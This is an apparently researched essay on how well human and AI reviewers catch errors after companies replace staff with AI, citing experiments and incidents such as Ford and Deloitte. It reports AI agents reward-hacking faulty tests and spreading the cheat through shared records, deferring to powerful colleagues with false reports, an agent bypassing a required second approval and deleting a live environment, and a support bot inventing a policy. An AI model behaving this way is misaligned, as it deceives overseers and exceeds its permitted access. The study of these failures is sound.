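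In an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers an unfamiliar code library to learn, and a random half of them could use an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a reviewer has to do. But people who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who only had it write the code.

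AI may even help beginners if it draws their attention to what they would have missed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The AI marked possible growths while the trainee still did the examination, so the result is weak evidence about trainees who no longer do the work.

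No single company has much reason to solve this problem. Training a junior costs money now, and another company may hire her once she is good enough to review. A company that trains nobody can recruit experienced reviewers for years, but if most companies do the same, there will eventually be too few to recruit. The shortage won't matter if AI's work no longer needs human review by then, but companies are deciding whom to train without knowing whether that will happen.

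### Ways to help reviewers catch more

Showing reviewers the evidence behind an answer often helps, but sources that seem to support a wrong answer can persuade them to accept it. In Chanda's study, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started out right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 where none seemed to.

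More detail about the AI's work doesn't reliably help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts while shown an AI's intermediate steps and supporting documents. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone. A reviewer probably gains more from evidence that the AI didn't select, such as the delivery record for the chairs.

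Planting known errors in the work people check can counter both the rarity of real errors and the boredom of looking for them. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people on a commercial platform label images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, and people got immediate feedback on those. When half of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, rather than a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

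Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no worked even better. With the lower share of cancerous images in the feedback, groups of nine who voted yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When other groups gave probabilities and the researchers corrected for people's tendency to guess too low, the groups missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells.

Seeded errors also solve the pay problem in theory. Yin and colleagues propose adding errors to a small share of the AI's output and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of invoices contain a seeded error and the bonus is $20, carefully checking an invoice earns the reviewer $1 on average, however good the AI becomes. The company would have to remove any seeded errors the reviewer misses before paying the invoices. It would also have to make seeded errors resemble the AI's real mistakes, or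 reviewers would learn to spot only the seeded ones.

A company can also send people only the cases in which the AI's confidence is low, as in the best arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues tested. How much reviewing this saves depends on how well low confidence predicts mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using experts' evaluations of the AI's past answers to set the threshold for review, so that the company releases an answer unreviewed only if similar past answers met the company's standard.

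When people review only the cases an AI flags, nobody sees the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, so the company also needs to sample unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance program. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought only 21 jurisdictions down to their target error rate, compared with 27 when ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, was added.

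Small samples are better for measuring errors than for stopping them. Suppose an AI pays 18,000 invoices without review and gets 1% of them wrong. A random 5% sample contains 900 invoices, including about 9 of the 180 errors. That is enough to roughly estimate the error rate and may reveal a pattern the company can fix, but the other 171 or so wrong payments still go out.

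## Whether AI checkers catch one another's errors, and how errors spread

In two experiments, physicians missed about two-thirds of an AI's mistakes, so a company may prefer to have a second AI check the first. How well this works depends on how readily the second AI accepts the first one's output and how often the two make the same mistake.

### How a personal opinion became an approved discount

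An agent in a chain often sees only what the previous agent wrote, not the evidence behind it. If that text contains an error, the agent builds on the error and passes the next agent a more finished piece of work that still contains it.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, published a good example. They ran simulated office workflows with agents based on ten different AI models. One workflow concerned an 18% discount for a customer, which the pricing committee had not approved. In one run, the error grew in four steps:

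1. In a meeting transcript, a finance manager expressed a personal inclination to support the discount.
2. A summary of the meeting left out that this was only a personal view.
3. The customer database recorded the request as reviewed.
4. The email to the customer presented the discount as approved.

Each change was small, and an agent that saw only the database entry would have had little reason to doubt it. In 38 of 150 runs (25%), the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The wrong status most often first appeared in the database. The summaries rarely got the decision wrong, but on the first pass 137 of 146 misstated how firm the information was, which probably made the later errors about status more likely.

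Wrong information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases. In 60 of those, later agents caught it before it reached the customer.

In another workflow, an agent with much the same job as the forwarding clerk passed a specialist agent's answers to a person who was allowed to see only some of the information. The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 of 90 runs, and the forwarding agent passed it on in 70 of those, so it caught about 4% of these errors. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did.

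Some errors, like the duplicate invoice, are visible only to someone who looks at several payments together. Ma and colleagues also had several service agents compensate the same customer. Each payment stayed within the agent's own limit, but in 47 of 60 runs the total exceeded the company's cap. The agents could look up earlier payments, but did so less often when under more pressure to perform.

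Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the handoff errors in 824 agent logs into four kinds:

| Kind of error | Share |
| --- | --- |
| A wrong result that later agents treated as true | 36.8% |
| A missing detail, such as a unit or a condition | 29.1% |
| A name or pronoun that agents took to mean different things | 27.3% |
| A task sent to an agent unsuited to it | 6.8% |

The researchers then added a small model that reads each handoff and asks a short question if something seems wrong, which raised accuracy by up to 4.69%. The gain may be modest because the most common kind of error is hard to see in the message itself. For example, a message can state a wrong total clearly and completely.

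### Agents that defer to power and hurry

An AI agent can defer to a senior colleague, much as a first officer may defer to a captain, even though it has no career to protect. Ma and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to establish the cause of an incident. A simulated colleague wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The agent's report also blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20% when the colleague was a vice president with power over the agent.

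A follow-up with 48 runs tested the colleague's title and power separately. The agents named the wrong cause in 54% of runs when the colleague had power over them and in 29% when the colleague didn't. The title alone made no clear difference. With so few runs, the apparent effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The agents' private conclusions were wrong as often as their public reports, so they don't seem to have noticed the truth and kept quiet. They also opened the evidence less often when the colleague had power over them (63% of runs compared with 79%), though this difference too could be chance. If the pattern is real, telling an agent to speak up won't help much, and the company would have to make it open the evidence.

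Telling AI agents to hurry can also make them less likely to catch errors. In a contract review, one reviewing agent had the company policy needed to spot the decisive problem, but the workflow sent the contract elsewhere in 149 of 240 runs. Of the changes that Ma and colleagues tried, removing time pressure did the most to improve both the choice of reviewer and the detection of the problem.

### How often different models make the same mistake

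A checking model that works out its own answer and compares it with the first model's will object to a wrong answer unless it has made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

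Models from the same company overlapped more, as you would expect. But more accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies, so a company that buys the two best models on the market may get less independence than it hopes for. (Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make two models that are both right count as sharing an error.)

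When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. They also describe research by Goel and colleagues from the same year, which used a different measure of similarity. It too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves.

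Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

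Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones (1 / 0.39). The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member.

A company might instead accept such a panel's unanimous answers and send the rest to a person. The nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, so people would still have to handle 681 items, and 9% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Both figures would probably be lower for invoices, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models were also old by late 2026.

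A newer study suggests that choosing models from different families does little by itself to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one, using both the models' answers and simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

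This is because the formula for shared misses includes the product of the two models' error rates, which stays the same however different the models are. A company would gain more from testing particular pairs, because the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the questions. Gorbett and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the best current models probably make fewer of these errors.

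### What a central checker adds to a team of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing agents on six kinds of task, including financial analysis, programming and office work. In the layout without a checker, several agents worked separately and a final step pasted their results together. In the central layout, a coordinating agent divided up the work and checked the results. In the debate layout, agents criticized one another's answers. All five layouts had the same computing budget.

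| Layout | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Average number of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7 |
| Several agents, no checker | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 28 |
| Coordinator plus debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44 |

The team without a checker failed 18% more often than a single agent. Adding a coordinator removed almost all of the extra failures, but the team then did only about as well as one agent while taking about four times as many turns. A company that splits one agent's job among five and then adds a checker may only be repairing the damage caused by the split.

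The paper also estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused. It describes this as errors growing 17.2-fold without a checker and 4.4-fold with one, but the figures don't measure how many more answers were wrong.

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent completed 35% of tasks, a team without a checker about 55% and a team with a coordinator 63%. Agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, and dividing the work this way produced most of the gain. The coordinator added the rest. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, the single agent completed 57% and the coordinated team only 28%.

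These were 2025 models, and under the fixed budget each agent in a team could do less. The coordinator also assigned the tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of its checking.

### A team of rivals in financial analysis

The most favorable figures for AI checking come from a commercial system for financial analysis. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them. All five authors work for Isotopes AI, which built the system.

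In this system, some agents write the code for an analysis and others, called critics, can reject the result and send it back. Writers and critics run on models from different companies, and the system sets the standards for approval before the work begins. The figure comes from 522 sessions with real users:

| What happened | Sessions |
| --- | --- |
| The work passed at the first attempt | 130 |
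| Agents fixed it after a code or chart critic objected | 344 |
| Agents fixed it after the final critic objected | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

The developers count the first three rows as successes, which gives 481 of 522 sessions, or 92.1%. But the 130 sessions in the first row contained no intercepted error. The critics and writers fixed 351 of the 392 sessions that needed correction, or 89.5%, which is only slightly lower.

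A bigger problem is that users decided what counted as an error. If a user accepted an analysis with a wrong total, the session counted as a success, and people often miss an AI's plausible mistakes. The developers also couldn't measure how often critics rejected correct work. So the figure shows that users were mostly satisfied after the critics reviewed the work, but not that the critics caught nine-tenths of the errors.

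A smaller test, with a known answer, was to compare nine invoices with a company's expense records and find a $40 discrepancy. A single agent got this right in 6 of 10 attempts and the full system in 18 of 20. With so few attempts, chance could explain the gap. The full system also differed from the single agent in ways other than having critics, so the critics may not be the cause.

The developers asked the single agent to verify its work in five attempts where it had found the right answer, and it switched to a wrong answer in three. They didn't report the same test on wrong answers, so we can't tell whether self-checking would have corrected any.

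An AI auditor in Ma and colleagues' study read the records of 100 runs and identified all 44 that contained a known failure. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs, and some of those problems may have been real. The auditor had an advantage over the agents in the chain because it saw the whole record and received company documents that the agents could have consulted but sometimes hadn't. Results depended heavily on the model. With the same instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro also found all 44 failures, but Grok 4.20 found only 18.

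### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The errors discussed so far harmed only the work that contained them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that an error can also change how other agents do their own work. He gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

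Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models showed the same pattern, though less strongly in some cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

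A good reviewer reduced the spread of cheating but didn't stop it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected, but the code still showed them a way to pass the test.

The formula for escaped errors is therefore incomplete when agents share a record, because it treats the number of errors as fixed before the checks begin. Here, one agent's error made the next agent's error more likely, even when the reviewer caught the first. For example, if an invoice agent discovers that payments split into small amounts skip review, other agents that can read its log may start splitting payments too.

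This complicates a sensible way to prevent handoff errors, which is to have agents work from a shared record. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) found in simulations that agents often did better with a shared, inspectable record than when they imitated human teams and lost information at each handoff. Such a record would have let the email agent see that nobody had approved the discount, but it would also show every shortcut to every agent. A company could keep rejected work in a log for human auditors and remove it from what other agents read.

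Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Switching to a new agent may also limit the damage. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

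Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often this happens in companies. But when he told teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

### Which designs make AI checks more independent

Using a different model for the check is easy, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Choosing a model from another company avoids the extra overlap in mistakes between models from the same company, but most good models still share some mistakes.

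Giving the checker separate evidence looks more promising. Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow in which agents deferred to the vice president by requiring an independent check of the evidence before the official report. The agents didn't blame the supplier in any of 20 new runs. To protect the restricted information, they made the system pass along the requester's permissions with the request, and it improperly disclosed nothing in 20 new runs. Across all five workflows, the original failure returned in 3 of 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. They tested these repairs with only one model, and a new audit found 30 other problems in the repaired workflows.

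Tests against outside facts are better still where they exist. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents do best in programming because software can test the result and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle more with legal work, which takes a qualified lawyer to verify, and with long-range plans, where early errors compound and there is no correct answer to compare against. Payments are closer to programming, since a few lines of code can compare an invoice with the order, the delivery record and earlier payments. But someone still has to check the test itself. Vaid's agents had a reason to cheat only because their test was faulty.

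Hiding the first answer from an AI checker should help for the same reason it helps human checkers, but the evidence is indirect. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same claims separately, and suggest that errors may overlap more when one model judges what another has written. This check is easy to try. The checking agent can work out what the company owes from the original invoice, and ordinary software can then compare that amount with the first answer.

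A company can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, and if two models do so, they share an error. On three of the four sets of questions, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. The test can't expose a mistake that both models make consistently, for example because neither was given the delivery record.

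## What companies that replaced staff with AI have reported

Researchers can plant errors and count who catches them, but few companies do. Most public statements by companies about replacing people with AI come from press calls, apologies and surveys. To tell whether error-catching suffered, you would want to compare how many errors went uncaught before and after the change, at a company that changed little else. The best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 don't provide that comparison, but they show what can go wrong and who notices.

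### Ford's "gray beards"

The most detailed case is Ford's. On a call in June 2026, its executives told reporters that over three years the company had brought in about 350 veteran engineers, known internally as "gray beards", to fix quality problems that had cost it billions of dollars (*Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, Bloomberg, via TTNews). Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could give AI its design requirements and get a high-quality product.

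Design requirements contain only what somebody thought to write down. An engineer who once saw a hose wear through might check for that on the next model, even if no requirement mentions it. According to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*, Poon said many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools. The tools would then have lacked the knowledge of how work goes wrong that helped the ships' plotters catch errors.

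Ford's quality problems showed up in its finished vehicles. The redesigned Super Duty truck it launched in 2023 had so many defects that Ford had to slow production and hold finished trucks for manual inspection, which cost $1 billion, according to Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026). *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024.

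The veterans now run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for ways a part could fail before the design reaches a factory. They also train junior staff and help reprogram the AI tools. One of them, Samuel Matt, worked with his team on a new option for the Explorer and found during early testing that part of the manual tailgate closure didn't work.

The engineers' review is a formal check. In its announcement, Ford (2026) calls them "internal auditors" and says they are free from daily production schedules, much like the evaluators on the navy ships. The executives described what the new engineers look for but not what the departed ones used to catch, so nobody outside Ford can say how much of the old error-catching has come back.

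Ford has also kept adding AI. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants now check details such as hose and electrical connections and alert the operator before a faulty part moves down the line. These checks suit a machine because a hose is either connected or not, and the operator can look at it right away.

### Whether AI had replaced the engineers

Many headlines were like BGR's *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* and Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* refers to "AI layoffs". Poon said that Ford had expected too much of AI and had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers, but he isn't quoted as saying that it replaced engineers with AI. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), he was vague about why the experienced engineers had left.

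Carscoops traces the lost expertise to 2019, when Ford cut 7,000 jobs under then chief executive Jim Hackett. Ford said the cuts would reduce bureaucracy and flatten its management structure. They came years before companies could plausibly replace engineers with generative AI. The Next Web adds that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried positions since 2020, so some people may have left after the AI tools arrived. But most likely, Ford first lost experienced people for other reasons and then found that AI didn't make up for the loss.

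The claim that Ford rehired 350 engineers is also unreliable. Accounts of who the engineers were changed over the summer, and Ford itself made one of the changes in a statement reprinted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*.

| Account | Number | Where they came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg's report of the press call, June | 350 | "Many" were former employees, others came from suppliers |
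| Ford's announcement, June | Roughly 300 | Not stated |
| Ford's statement to Rosenholtz, July | More than 350 | "Internal promotions or new talent" |
| Carscoops, September | Around 350 | Other automakers, suppliers and internal promotions |

None of these accounts gives the number of former employees among the 350. Some did return, since Galhotra said on the call that Ford "brought back technical specialists". Ford promoted others from within, so the number of rehires is below 350, perhaps well below.

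Ford seems, roughly, to have thinned out its experienced staff and later bought software in the hope of needing fewer of them. This supports the view that experienced people catch many errors, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The case would directly test what happens when AI replaces the reviewer in the invoice example if Ford had dismissed its inspectors and given their work to AI.

### What Ford's quality ranking measures

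On June 25, 2026, the day after the call, Ford came first among mainstream brands in a well-known study of new cars. JD Power (2026) surveyed 78,514 buyers after 90 days of ownership and added repair data from dealers. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, which by its own account was 41 fewer than a year earlier, a drop of about 21% from 193. The industry's figure fell by 9%, from 192 to 175.

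These problems reached the customer, so they are escaped errors in a loose sense, but the study counts anything owners find annoying as well as real defects. Cupholders, which had become easier to reach and held more sizes of bottle, made the largest single contribution to the improvement across the industry.

Ford also made many changes beyond its engineering staff. It put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one leader in 2023 and replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and credits this with a 30% drop in problems at the launch of new models. It also tests vehicles for longer, now the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles.

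You could even use the ranking to argue for automated checks. Ford's largest gain was in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections), the only category that got worse across the industry. The company credits better software, which it now runs through hundreds of thousands of automated test scenarios before it reaches a car. Ford's new 40-person software quality team also contributed, but the hardware veterans probably had little to do with the gain.

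Ford's recall record is less flattering. By late June the company had issued 51 recalls in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than double the number of any other US manufacturer. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator, which is reasonable because many concern cars designed years ago, but he couldn't say when they would fall. In October, Whiston (2026) judged in *Ford Earnings* that Ford was controlling its warranty costs well. So Ford's quality has probably improved, and the veterans may well have contributed, but the public figures don't separate their effect from other causes.

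The OECD nevertheless added the case to its monitor of AI incidents, as *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026). The entry, based on a press article, attributes 94 recalls and several fatal crashes to AI that had failed to incorporate experts' knowledge. But the crashes involved BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system, whereas the press call was about tools that check designs and parts. Anyone who counts entries in such a database would therefore include deaths that had nothing to do with replacing engineers.

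### Poor service and lost error-catching

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-center jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union countered that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and let the staff keep them.

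The bank had misjudged how much work there was. Customers may have waited longer, but neither the bank nor the union said that more mistakes had reached customers. The case is almost worthless as evidence about error-catching, although people often cite it alongside Ford's.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer chats, the work of about 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Siemiatkowski gave no figures, and "lower quality" could mean wrong answers or merely irritating ones.

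However, when Klarna launched its chatbot, it reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries and took this as a sign that the AI was resolving problems more accurately. The drop would reflect fewer errors if customers stopped writing because their problems were solved, but some may have just given up.

Customer service staff can catch errors that start elsewhere in a company. An agent who takes five calls in a morning about the same double charge may informally alert the billing team. A bot that only refunds each caller could leave the billing fault in place.

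*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. Customers complained about a login bug to the company's support agent, an AI that signed itself "Sam". It told them that the software was working as intended, under a policy that limited each account to one device. The AI had made up the policy and explained away a real fault. A human agent might have made the same guess, but would probably have asked a colleague after the third complaint. The mistake came to light only after customers complained publicly.

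### A report with invented sources

Deloitte Australia delivered a report containing errors, but it is not clear that AI had replaced anyone who would have caught them. The firm produced the report for an Australian government department in 2025 for about A$440,000. It contained academic references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed in the new version that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

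Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic from outside Deloitte, found the errors after the department had published the report. He saw at a glance that something looked wrong, because the report credited a colleague in his field with a book he had never heard of, on a subject she was unlikely to have written about. Deloitte's reviewers and the department's staff could have searched for the title too, but it would have looked like any other footnote to a reader who didn't know the field.

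Deloitte hasn't said who reviewed the report or whether it used fewer people than usual. If the usual staff reviewed it, the case is an example of reviewers missing AI errors, as the physicians who read AI-drafted messages did. A junior employee who looked up the references herself might have prevented the errors, as might a program that checked whether each reference existed.

### An outage at Amazon and a sign-off that didn't happen

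In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division gave its coding agent, Kiro, a bug to fix. Kiro deleted the software environment to rebuild it, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon normally requires two people to approve a change to a live system. But according to Wang and colleagues, the agent had inherited the elevated access of the engineer it worked for, which let it bypass the second approval.

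In a public statement in February 2026, Amazon disputed that AI was to blame for the outage. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically overly broad access settings, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Wang and colleagues, relying on press reports, call this at least the second such disruption within months.

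The two explanations don't really conflict. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but few engineers would do so to fix a bug, and one who considered it would probably have told someone first. The broad access had been tolerable because the person holding it was cautious, and the company lost that caution when an agent took over. No manager had decided to remove the second approval, just as nobody in the invoice example decided to stop the clerk's phone calls.

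Of these cases, Amazon's most clearly shows a missing check followed by a failure and then a restored check. But it is a single incident, and Amazon hasn't published how many bad changes its reviewers stopped before or after it.

### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Surveys cover many more companies, but most come from firms with a commercial interest in the results. Careerminds, which companies hire to advise on layoffs and help dismissed employees find new jobs, and Robert Half, a staffing agency, have both surveyed employers about rehiring after AI-related cuts. Findings that employers cut too hastily are good publicity for Careerminds, as findings that they are hiring again are for Robert Half. This may affect which questions the firms ask and which results they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

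Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, reported in 2025 that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 21% of all the leaders surveyed, although people often shorten the finding to "more than half of companies regret replacing staff with AI". A leader who dismissed the right number of people but the wrong individuals could also have admitted a wrong decision.

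Rehiring is a poor measure of how much error-catching a company has lost. The Commonwealth Bank kept its staff because it had too many calls. Other companies rehire because sales recover, or because the AI costs more than they expected. A company that doesn't notice its errors has no reason to rehire people to catch them, even if there are many. Researchers would learn more by asking companies whether they counted the errors that reached customers before the cuts, whether they still do, and how the number has changed.

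### What 695 reported incidents contain

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 from two public databases, where nearly all entries originate in press reports. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure in interactions between people and AI agents. They also recorded how autonomously each system was working. In low-autonomy incidents a person took part at each step, while in high-autonomy ones the person mainly delegated, approved or watched.

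In 152 of the 695 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected other people or later work. Of these, 114 were low-autonomy incidents, in which the error was most often in a finished output that looked correct, as in Deloitte's report. A person was involved at every step of these 114 incidents and the error still got through, which fits the experiments in which reviewers missed most of an AI's plausible mistakes.

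In the other 38 incidents, which were high-autonomy, the error could spread through several steps before anyone saw it. Lovable, a service that builds apps from written instructions, produced a login check with reversed logic that let in the people it should have blocked. Nothing in the building or publishing process caught the flaw. More than 170 apps went out with it, and one exposed 18,697 users' records.

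Errors went undetected in 25% of the low-autonomy incidents and 16% of the high-autonomy ones. Some errors by autonomous agents, such as deleting a company's database, are hard to miss, so this difference doesn't show that involving people makes errors harder to notice. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such differences, because their counts describe what the press reported, not how often things go wrong. The databases also leave out every case in which the person caught the error, so they can't be used to calculate how often people catch errors.

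The collection is incomplete even as a list of what the press reported. The researchers checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total. The two databases also overlap little. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 and the other 16, with only six in both, which makes 30 different incidents. If the two had collected their cases independently, you would expect about 53 such incidents to exist (20 × 16 / 6), so both would have missed about 23. They probably missed more, because both rely on the press and so tend to miss the same stories.

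### Why successes and silent errors stay out of the record

Companies that removed a human step and then measured fewer errors are harder to find but matter just as much. The best example remains the Stockholm hospital that replaced the second reader of its mammograms with no apparent fall in detection. Klarna's drop in repeat inquiries is a weaker example. Ford's cameras and software tests probably reduced errors, but Ford added them to its human checks, so they don't show what happens when a company removes those checks.

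The shortage of such examples is weak evidence that they are rare. A company that replaces its forwarding clerk and sees no change has nothing to announce. If errors fall, publishing the improvement means admitting how many there were before. Many companies don't have that earlier count, because nobody logged the mistakes the clerk caught. Companies that announce good results often sell AI or want investors to see them as modern, and they tend to report hours saved rather than error rates.

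Other biases make AI look safer than it is. A duplicate payment that no one notices never gets recorded as an incident, and it may count as a success, since the invoice went out faster and nobody complained. Companies also have good reason to settle errors with customers privately. Deloitte's errors became public because the government published the report and an expert happened to read it. The same mistakes in a confidential report to a private client might never have become public.

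You can't calculate how far these biases cancel out. Suppose 1,000 companies replace a clerk with AI. Fewer errors escape at 600 of them and more escape at the other 400, but only ten of the 400 have a failure dramatic enough for the press. The public would read about ten failures and perhaps a few successes announced by AI vendors. If more errors escaped at only 100 of the companies, and the same ten made the news, the coverage would look the same.

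## How to measure what a layer catches before removing it

A company considering removing its forwarding clerk can run its own tests without waiting for other companies to publish their results. It can log what she catches, plant errors to see how many she stops, and then try working without her in a few departments. The main difficulty is that most of what she does isn't recorded.

### Why incident reports miss most catches

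Incident reports contain very few of the errors a layer catches. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues audited patient records at two Australian children's hospitals for *Paediatric medication incident reporting* and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had caught 580 of them, but only 25 had an incident report. More reports also don't mean more errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues compared two Sydney hospitals in *What are incident reports telling us?* and found that the one with more incident reports had the lower error rate.

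Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 staff at a Canadian hospital to learn why they fix problems without reporting them. Most fixed a problem and moved on because no patient had been harmed, or because the problem seemed unique or too common to mention. One nurse said that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every wrong bag of fluid they picked up and put back.

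Volunteers trimming a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 ran into a similar problem. Their rule was to delete any part that no other file used. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) found 454,574 such parts, 96.5% of which were used inside their own file. After one deletion broke the software, the volunteers restored six of the eight deleted parts within minutes. A company that dismisses the clerk because it finds no reports of her catches can't undo its mistake so quickly.

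### Logging what people catch

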